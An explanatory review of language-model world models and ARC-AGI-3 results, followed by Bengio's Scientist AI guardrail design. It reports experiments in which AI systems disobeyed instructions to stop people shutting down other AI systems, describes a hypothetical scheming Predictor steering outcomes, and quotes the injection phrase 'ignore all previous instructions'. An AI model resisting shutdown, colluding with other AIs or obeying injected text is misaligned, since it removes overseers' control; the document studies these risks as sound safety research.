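An agent's knowledge of the world helps it plan only if it can predict what its actions will do. A language model can make such predictions itself, or it can write a program that makes them. Researchers have tried both since 2023, mostly in text games, websites and small puzzle worlds. Programs are easier to check, and their long forecasts stay more accurate. But in recent tests, better memory and stronger language models account for more of the progress than the programs do.

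### Language models as simulators

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, or RAP, which uses one language model for two jobs. The model suggests possible next steps, and it also predicts the state that each step would lead to. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, it might suggest "pick up the red block" and predict that the blue block underneath will then be free. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method, decides which steps to explore:

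1. From the current state, the program follows the steps that have scored best so far, with a bonus for steps it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of this path, the language model suggests new steps and predicts their results.
3. A reward function scores the outcome.
4. The program credits the score to every step on the path, then starts again.

The search doesn't interact with a real environment, so the program may choose a plan that can't work if the model wrongly predicts that the blue block is free.

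WebDreamer uses a similar method on websites. A language model predicts the result of each possible click or keystroke before the agent acts. According to the 2026 survey *World Models*, WebDreamer outperformed agents that did not look ahead.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of state changes in text games to test GPT-4's predictions separately from any planning. They found its performance impressive but concluded that it was still an unreliable simulator.

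Planning chains many predictions together, so small errors compound. With independent errors, the chance that a whole forecast is right is:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent can limit the damage from prediction errors by checking the real state after each action and planning again. Some errors don't affect what the agent does, but others that look small are serious. For example, a predicted shop page could match the real one in every word except "sold out". *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that the usual scores for text simulators measure overlap in wording, so a high score does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one.

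Training language models to predict an environment's next state makes them better simulators. *From Word to World* (2025) trained them to do this over many turns of interaction. With enough varied data, the models kept track of the state over long sequences, and agents that used them made safer decisions and learned more efficiently. The gains depended on the environment's complexity and on whether the training data covered the kinds of behaviour agents would try. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites RLVR-World, a system in which reinforcement learning produced more accurate simulators than supervised fine-tuning alone.

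### World models written as code

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a contrast between these systems, in which the language model simulates the world, and WorldCoder, in which it builds a simulation. Tang, Key and Ellis presented WorldCoder in 2024. It works in a loop:

1. The agent acts and records each state, action, next state and reward.
2. The language model writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward.
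3. The system runs the program on the recorded actions. If a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the code.
4. A planner runs the program forward to look for actions that lead to a reward.
5. The agent carries out the plan. Any surprise goes into the record, and the loop returns to step 3.

Suppose a player at position (2, 3) moves right and ends up at (3, 3). The first program might add 1 to the first coordinate for every move right. When the player later walks into a wall and stays put, the program fails on that record, and the language model adds an exception for walls.

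Planning takes little compute because step 4 runs only Python, without calling the language model. Chu and colleagues add that WorldCoder needs little experience and can move to a new environment by editing its code.

Errors in a program also differ from those in the table above. A correct rule for walls is still correct after a thousand steps, but if the rule is missing, the program makes a mistake every time the player meets a wall. The replay in step 3 can expose this mistake only if the record includes a wall.

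WorldCoder separates knowledge from inference as Bengio wanted, though by a different method. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the division as one between writing the code and running it. WorldCoder is especially close to the revised design Bengio described to Smith, in which a network generates pieces of theory and the system tests them against observations. But its planner starts a new search for each problem, whereas Bengio proposed a trained inference machine. It also keeps a single program, whereas he wanted probabilities over rival theories.

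Other systems divide the work differently:

- *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) applies tree search to the writing itself. The program tries many versions of the code and uses the results of running them to guide further repairs.
- *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) keeps the rules of a game as written text. A language model reads the rules, the current state and a possible action, then describes the next state in words. A person can inspect the rules, but the language model may still misapply them.
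- Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combine many small programs by multiplying their predictions, with the aim of modelling worlds more complex than grids. If one program gives a wet road a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, and both have equal weight, the combined probability is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The sparse factor graph in Bengio's consciousness prior has the same form.

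### Learning unfamiliar games with OPINE-World

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each completed level is scored by dividing the human action count by the agent's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 100%. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight. No frontier model scored above 0.37% at launch.

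Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, extended the WorldCoder approach to these games. WorldCoder starts with a ready-made symbolic description of the state, such as the player's coordinates, but ARC-AGI-3 provides only a grid of coloured cells. OPINE-World keeps three records of a game: notes in ordinary language, including hypotheses too vague to program; counts of what each action has done to each type of object; and a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. Its loop is:

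1. Divide the new picture into objects, match them with the objects in the previous picture, and store the change.
2. Update the counts.
3. Compare the program's predictions with everything in the store. After a mismatch, abandon the current plan, collect a few related examples and have the language model repair the program.
4. If the program fits the record, search it for a sequence of actions that should earn a reward.
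5. If there is no such sequence, try the actions whose effects are most uncertain.

In one public game, clicking a square changes it to the next colour, and the player must make every square match the colour that neighbouring clues specify. In later levels, a click may also change nearby squares. A program that contains only the simpler rule will mispredict the first such click, which triggers a repair.

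The counts show where to look. For n observations of an action and m possible effects, OPINE-World estimates the probability of effect e as

q(e) = (1 + count of e) / (m + n)

and measures uncertainty by the entropy of q divided by log m, which runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete ignorance. Suppose five clicks changed only the clicked square and three also changed its neighbours. The estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the uncertainty is 0.97. The game has no randomness, so mixed results mean that the program is missing a distinction. If the three odd clicks were all on squares with a special mark, splitting the squares by that mark lowers the uncertainty to 0.59 and 0.72. What remains comes from having few observations.

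Using Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and 160 of their 183 levels, for a score of 78.4%. Without the counts, it completed 12 games and scored 58.2%. In two games, this version repeated similar actions and never tested the crucial interaction. Occasional random actions were a poor substitute for the counts and often disrupted plans that would have worked.

Courtis and colleagues also tested ways to organise the program, using one demanding game. Programs that had to use a separate class for each object type's rules predicted new situations worst, because the interactions between objects didn't divide neatly between classes. The most accurate programs described objects separately but worked out their interactions together. They also needed the least rewriting when the researchers changed one local rule. This supports Bengio and Hu's case for knowledge that a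 learner can revise piece by piece, but it suggests that designers should not fix the boundaries between pieces in advance.

### How much does the program help?

OPINE-World differs from a bare language model in many ways, so its score does not show how much the executable program contributes. The same problem affected Rodionov's first agent, which solved 15 of the public games with GPT-5.5, according to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026).

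*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, and the third was regularly prompted to simplify that program. The fourth added tools for checking that the program reproduced every recorded picture exactly. The table gives their percentage scores on the 25 public games.

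| Language model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The checked version always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Using a stronger language model or more reasoning usually made a larger difference than the choice of version.

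The text-only agent could still run Python and write throwaway scripts, so the experiment tests the value of maintaining a program rather than the value of using code at all. The checked version also came with templates and other tools, which may account for part of its lead. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences in the table may be noise. In one game, the checked version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with GPT-5.4, both at extra-high effort.

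In a later comparison using GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an updated text-only agent completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0%, while the checked version scored 98.8%. At this level of ability, requiring the program adds little to the score. However, GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores under different harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, without code execution. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old material, which raised GPT-5.6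 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Scores also depend on the game set. The official leaderboard uses semi-private games, while community results use the easier public ones. The table gives scores in per cent and separates them by both differences.

| Model | Standard harness, semi-private games | Standard harness, public games | Retained reasoning and summaries, public games | Agent with a world model in code, public games |
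|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – | – | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | – | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 68.3 | 100.0 | – |

Courtis and colleagues claim an improvement from 1.5% to 78.4%, but the 1.5% is the leaderboard score that Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports for Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison probably mixes harder and easier games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which has the same problem. On the public games, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7% even without the extra settings.

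GPT-5.6 Sol's public score rose from 13.3% with the standard harness to 38.3% with better memory, 96.0% as Rodionov's text-only coding agent and 98.8% with a checked program. Most of this gain came in set-ups that did not require an executable world model.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show how much memory matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score on the semi-private games of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that retains reasoning and summarises long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

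Astra also wrote explicit world models without being told to. With the standard harness, its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate harness that allowed code, it wrote simulators and planners for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. WorldCoder uses much the same loop, but Astra set this one up itself.

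With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. How impressive this is depends on the baseline, which two sources define differently. ARC Prize defines it as the median among people who completed the level, while The Decoder's launch article defines it as the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

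Success on these games may not carry over to others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Claude Opus 4.8. These results could mean Opus 5's training included puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3.

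### Proving that a goal is out of reach

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used explicit world models to prove that game levels are impossible to solve, which a failed search does not show. Their system, AWM, learns a game by checking Python hypotheses against every recorded action. It then merges related rules and translates the result into Lean, a formal proof language.

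In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player has to fill each slot with the right colour. AWM first described the buttons with eleven hypotheses, then replaced those hypotheses with a single rule that every button only rearranges the tiles. Rearranging tiles cannot change how many there are of each colour, so a short proof shows that no sequence of presses can solve a level that needs a yellow tile and has none.

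For levels with a limited budget of actions, AWM looks for a function V that gives a lower bound on the remaining cost from each state w. It must satisfy

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)

for every legal action a that leads from w to w′, and it must be zero or less at the goal. Adding up the inequalities along any winning sequence shows that the total cost is at least V at the start. If that is 19 and the budget is 18, the level is impossible.

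Pan and colleagues tested this on two levels with budgets just below the true minimum. AWM produced a complete proof in all six runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra produced none in twelve, although they had coding tools. Only four of AWM's six bounds were right at first, because in the other two runs the proof was valid but the learned rules were wrong. When told that a solution existed below its bound, AWM corrected its rules and proved the right bound. Separating knowledge from inference made the faulty rules easier to find and fix, but even perfect inference could not show that they were faulty.

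The simplified rules also transferred well. Pan and colleagues froze AWM's model of the tile game and tested it on changed layouts. It predicted the next arrangement correctly in all 4,160 cases. In another game, the final rules accepted over 99% of valid changes on unfamiliar screens, compared with 67% to 70% for the hypotheses before simplification. Bengio and Hu would expect such gains from a compact world model.

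AWM's score of 99.9% on the public games is less informative, because in 22 of the 25 games the scored run followed unscored sessions on the same game. The scored runs used 7,448 actions, 43% of the human baseline's 17,135, but all sessions together used 24,604, 44% more than the baseline.

### Models learned from video and action

All these games have fixed rules and a small set of possible actions, and ARC Prize stresses that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Courtis and colleagues say that OPINE-World would need major changes to handle randomness or continuous motion. An agent that pours water or folds a shirt faces both, and the rules for how water and cloth move are hard to write as a short program.

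LeCun's answer is to learn a world model from video and action. He argues that language carries only part of what people know, and that they learn much of the rest by watching and acting. He also thinks a model should not try to predict every pixel. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder E turns an observation x into a list of numbers, and a predictor P tries to work out the encoding of a later observation y. In a version that takes the agent's action a into account, a simple form of the training error is

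‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact ripples in a puddle, and keep the fact that the road is wet. It could also reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every observation the same encoding, so training has to prevent this. To plan, an agent can compare the predicted results of different actions with the encoding of its goal.

V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this approach to video. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites it as evidence that a model doesn't need to reconstruct pixels to learn representations useful for both understanding and planning.

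Those who expect language models to suffice can reply that next-token training works on more than descriptions of the world. Zhu explains that a record of observations and actions is also a sequence, so a single network can learn a policy by predicting the actions and a world model by predicting the observations. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, since language models' scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, partly because of better harnesses. But the models received the games as text, so the results are little evidence about learning physics from sight and touch.

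Like LeCun, Bengio wants a world model that predicts at an abstract level, and his example of the falling blocks is also an argument against predicting pixels. But his main complaint about language models is that they mix knowledge with inference, and training on video would not fix that. He also wants the world model to represent causes and the probabilities of rival explanations. If a road is equally likely to be wet or dry, the single prediction that minimizes the error above lies halfway between the two encodings and may not correspond to any real road. The kind of model Bengio wants would keep both possibilities, with a probability for each.

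Bengio also differs from those who expect language models to suffice, because he and Hu doubted that further scaling would make the models' reasoning reliable. But the short-term route in their 2023 post still starts with a language model.

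## Scientist AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Bengio argued for a separate world model mainly as a way to make reasoning reliable, but since 2024 his main argument has been safety. He argues that a system that predicts what would happen, without favouring any outcome, could check other AI systems' actions before they cause harm. He calls his design for such a system Scientist AI. Its theory has become detailed, but the 2026 paper that sets out the design reports no experiments.

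### Goals that nobody chose

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that both stages of training can give a language model goals its developers never chose. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate people, who want to stay alive and to protect others like them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for pleasing people or completing tasks, and almost any task is easier for a system that has more resources and stays switched on. He pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed their instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. He suspects this behaviour comes from imitation, because reward does not explain it well. He concedes that nobody can be sure current safety methods will fail, but he considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

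In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared his alternative to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone. A very good simulator of those laws would be trustworthy for that reason. He wants to train a network that is just as neutral about anything people can put into words.

### A bound on harm when the true theory is unknown

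Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) took a first step in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which studies a guardrail, a check that can block an AI agent's action before it happens. This is difficult because several theories of the world may fit the data but give very different risks for the same action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
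| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.062. But if theory C is true, the real risk is eight times as high. The 2024 upper bound is therefore the harm probability of the theory with the largest product, which here is C, at 0.50.

The proof is short. Call the true theory τ* and the chosen one τ̃, and write h for the probability of harm under a theory. By the way τ̃ was chosen,

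P(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) h(τ*)

If the true theory has the highest posterior, P(τ*) is at least P(τ̃), so h(τ̃) must be at least h(τ*). The true theory will have the highest posterior after enough independent observations, provided that its prior probability was above zero and that the data can distinguish it from the other theories. In the table, the true theory would then be A, with a risk of 0.01, so a limit of 0.50 is very cautious.

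Another version of the result does not require independent observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its posterior stays at or above 0.005 with at least 95% probability. A guardrail can then use the highest harm estimate among the theories with posteriors of at least 0.005, of which there can be at most 200. However, nobody knows the true theory's prior, and the guardrail could block every useful action because of a single theory above the threshold that overestimates harm.

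Both versions also assume that someone can compute the posterior. The later papers are largely about how to train a network to approximate it.

### The 2025 design and LawZero

The name "Scientist AI" comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published in February 2025. Their design kept the two parts of the 2023 proposal, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. Both parts represent uncertainty. The world model resembles the one Bengio had described to Smith.

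But the reason for building it had changed. According to the abstract on LawZero's *Research* page, the leading companies are building general agents that plan, act and pursue goals, which risks misuse and an irreversible loss of human control. Scientist AI was instead meant to explain the world without acting in it.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a meeting at Mila, dates the founding to June 2025 and describes LawZero as a Mila spin-off funded by philanthropy and grants. In a non-technical overview, LawZero staff divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). They aim to increase the first while limiting the other two.

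### Statements, facts and claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the world with true-or-false variables. Each variable has a statement as its name, in ordinary language, mathematics or code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement, but "Hello!" is not, because it is neither true nor false. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and outputs Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as an example output for the Montreal statement.

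The Predictor would train on roughly the same text as a language model, but only after *contextualisation*, which rewrites every record as one of two kinds:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven theorem.
- A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, place and date.

Most text falls into the second category. A web page's claim that the Earth accelerates constantly upward gets the prefix "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025", so the record is true even though the claim is false. Similarly, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua uttered Hello!" In 2025 Bengio called the process "truthification", because every statement in the resulting data is meant to be true.

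The same rewriting should make the system harder to hijack. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives only a report that somebody wrote those words.

Language models usually get text without such labels, and a sentence in the prompt can override what they learned in training. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked models questions such as which country Tokyo is in. Each question followed either a true sentence about something else ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

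| Sentence before the question | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 80.3 | 74.1 |
| True, about something else | 35.6 | 76.2 | 55.9 |
| False, about the same subject | 29.9 | 63.0 | 46.5 |

The base version of Llama 3.1 fell furthest, from 79.4% to 22.4%. Some of these errors may be reasonable, since a reader told that Tokyo is part of France could take it as the premise of a story. The models are also small by current standards. The study shows the problem that contextualisation is meant to solve, but it did not test whether labelling the false sentence as somebody's claim would help.

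Liu and Chu also found a partial remedy that takes fewer resources. Switching off 2% to 4% of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, roughly halved the models' tendency to favour a sentence from the prompt. When the prompt contained a true but irrelevant sentence, average accuracy on a related test rose only from 60.7% to 64.5%.

### The truth of a claim as a latent variable

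Labelling a sentence as a claim does not show whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to be trained to consider "x is true" as a possible cause whenever a record reports that someone claimed x. The system has to assign a probability to that latent variable, alongside other explanations such as a mistake or a motive to lie.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4, and three sources assert it. Each source is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true. If the sources are independent, the odds are multiplied by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second and third sources copied the first, they add no evidence, and the odds become 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A system that only counted how often people repeat the claim would treat the two cases the same.

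The Predictor will often lack information about which sources copied others. Suppose three reports make a claim that had a 0.2 probability of being true before they appeared. An independent source would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and there was initially a 50% chance that two of the reports would be copied from the third. Given the three matching reports, the probability that the claim is true is 0.61. Their agreement also raises the probability of copying from 50% to 75%. Dates and names in the records could show whether copying occurred, which is one reason to keep them.

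### The posterior as the training target

The 2026 paper also supplies causal models, in the form of computer programs. The prior P₀ gives some probability to every such program, with more for shorter ones. Taking account of the n records in the dataset Dₙ gives the posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches zero only when Q equals Pₙ on every query. They don't specify the exact loss, but cite DAG-GFlowNet, a system for sampling causal graphs, as an early implementation.

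They call the resulting answers "honest" in the narrow sense that the prior and the data determine each answer, regardless of its effect on the listener. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

A real Predictor can only approximate the posterior, and false confidence is an especially dangerous kind of error. The paper defines a failure at caution level ρ as either of the following:

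- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) > ρ

At a caution level of 0.1, an answer above 0.95 counts as a failure if the posterior is below 0.9. An answer below 0.05 also counts as a failure if the posterior is above 0.1, and this second error is the one that would let a guardrail pass a dangerous action. An answer of 0.94 when the posterior is 0.3 does not count as a failure at this level, but it does at level 0.2.

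Every failure at level 0.1 involves an error of more than 0.05, so failures become rare if the Predictor's errors shrink towards zero on nearly all the queries it receives. The paper assumes that the errors shrink this way, given enough computation. Even then, the Predictor could give a confident wrong answer to a rare kind of query.

Nobody can yet know whether a future harm will happen, so the system is asked about the posterior probability of the harm instead. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01" is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine it, although working it out may take more computation than anyone has. Bengio would therefore train the system to give accurate intervals for such probabilities, and treat an uncertain answer as a reason not to act.

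### The Explainer

When a question is too hard for a network to answer in one pass, a second network called the Explainer proposes latent statements that may bear on it. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities. One example of a latent statement is a proof sketch, since a good sketch can make someone much more confident that a conjecture follows from the axioms.

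For the wet road, the question might be whether the roofs are wet too. The Explainer proposes "It rained". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.69, then gives wet roofs a probability of 0.95 with rain and 0.05 without it. The average is

0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.67

If the Predictor's direct answer had been 0.9, the two routes would give different answers, and training would penalise the inconsistency. The statement about rain also gives the user a reason for the answer that they can read and check. The Explainer only selects what to consider, and the Predictor estimates how likely it is to be true. LawZero describes the pair as a generator checked by a neutral estimator.

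Like Bengio's earlier inference machines, the Explainer is a form of amortised inference, because it learns during training which explanations are worth considering.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can alter the event it describes. The 2026 design therefore treats the release of a prediction as an intervention, do(Q̃ = q), where Q̃ is the published forecast and q its value. Publishing q may change the future but cannot change the past. The system can then look for a forecast that is still correct after people have read it:

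q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

Suppose the probability that a shop runs out of umbrellas is 0.1 + 0.6q, where q is the published forecast of that probability, because people rush to buy umbrellas when the forecast is high. Publishing 0.1 would raise the true probability to 0.16, and publishing 0.5 would make it 0.4. The only consistent forecast is 0.25, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

Other cases have several consistent answers. A forecast that a bank will probably fail may start a run on it, while a reassuring forecast keeps it open, so failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 might both prove accurate, and accuracy is not enough to choose between them. The 2026 paper leaves this choice to the scaffold, which may prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that people can inspect. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, Bengio had said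 in February that the choice should ignore downstream effects, so the design seems to have changed on this point.

### Consequence invariance

A Predictor that gained from its own accuracy might try to make the world easier to predict. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

To prevent this, the design requires *consequence invariance*. Training may reward a Predictor for explaining the records it was given, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. Developers also may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on how accurate each version's forecasts proved after release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers may add later events to the dataset for a new training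 run as ordinary records.

The formal definition uses reshufflings of the future, written σ, that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves left or right along a number line. Any probability between 25% and 75% that is published as the forecast for a step to the right becomes the true probability. A scheming Predictor could therefore steer the point to +5 by forecasting 75% when the point is left of +5 and 25% when it is right of +5, and all its forecasts would be accurate. But left and right are interchangeable under the prior, so an invariant Predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it steers the point towards +5 from one position, it must steer it equally towards −5 from the mirror-image position, so it can't steer the point to +5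 from everywhere.

The same rule would allow the Predictor to steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection is therefore only as strong as the symmetries of the world in question. The posterior is always invariant, but a half-trained network probably is not, so the paper requires the training process to be invariant instead. It acknowledges that this would be hard to verify from the Predictor's behaviour.

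### Release through the guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to check the consequences. The designers first specify a harmful event H. The scaffold then compares the probability of H if it releases the answer q with the probability if it stays silent, given the context c:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = no prediction))

Here "logit" means the log-odds, and negative values of Δ count as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold gives no prediction.

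In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that revealing that probability would lead to serious harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. With a threshold of 0.1, the user would get no prediction.

Log-odds make the check sensitive to small risks. Doubling a risk from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, although the paper ignores changes below a chosen minimum probability. The check assumes that silence is the safe choice, which may not hold when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

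The effects of harmless-looking answers can also add up. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.05 would all pass a threshold of 0.1, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, for everything the system releases. They do not prove that the individual checks keep the total below this limit, so developers would have to show this for each use.

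### What became of the 2023 split

The division between world model and inference machine is much less visible in the 2026 design.

| | World model | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Hu, 2023 | A separate learned model that scores solutions | A large network that trains against those scores |
| Scientist AI, February 2025 | A component that generates theories | A component that answers questions from the theories |
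| Scientist AI, July 2026 | Causal models within the posterior that training aims at | The Predictor, with help from the Explainer |

In the latest version, the causal models help to define the right answers, but the Predictor's own connections store what the system has learned about the world and also do the inference. No separate network holds the world model. Bengio and Hu had criticised language models for the same arrangement. The remaining differences from a language model are the labelled data, the training target and the requirement that explanations be explicit and consistent.

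With a separate rain table, a user could change P(rain) for the rainy season and recalculate, but a Predictor user would have to state the change in the context and trust the network to take it into account. On the other hand, the Predictor has no fixed world model whose errors it could exploit for high scores, as a 2023-style inference machine might. Users can also ask it directly about causes.

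According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, Bengio repeated his original argument in the panel discussion at Mila, saying that exact inference takes exponentially more information to specify than the model it draws on. But the most important separation for safety is now between predicting and acting. The Predictor estimates what is true, while the scaffold selects which questions to put to it and which outputs to release.

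### The safety bound

Even if the posterior is a safe target, training might produce a dangerous Predictor before it reaches the posterior. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this. The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random settings with which training begins. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training,

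P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof applies the two definitions to each band and adds up the results. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

Bengio argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. He compares causing such harm by accident to winning at Go by chance. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred such moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper describes a guardrail that monitors a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be harmed through 100 bad turns each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a probability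 of 0.01 and all were independent, the total probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But errors in a neural network are not independent. A single learned habit, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000. As the paper notes, the theorem does not rely on independence, but the tiny number does. An appendix gives a more careful estimate for errors spread evenly over many dimensions. If 1,000 of a million dimensions matter for the harm, they would receive 0.1% of the squared error on average, and the probability that they receive 1% or more is below 10⁻³⁰⁵⁰. According to the appendix, this advantage can disappear if the loss hardly penalises the harmful errors, which is what a shared blind spot might look like.

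Even if dangerous Predictors are rare before training, training could still find them. Winning strategies in Go are extremely rare among random ones, but AlphaGo found them because its training rewarded winning. Accurate Predictors are also rare, and the design depends on training to find them. The argument therefore depends heavily on C_bad being small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be, because consequence-invariant training does not reward causing harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident. That is plausible for elaborate schemes but less convincing for simple biases, which training could favour because they are easy to learn.

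Nobody has measured either factor, and the paper states that neither can be computed directly in practice. It proposes a search that could disprove the claim, in which researchers would look for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, though a search that found none would not prove that it is. Nearly all networks with random settings predict badly, so sampling the accurate ones would require special methods, such as those physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy.

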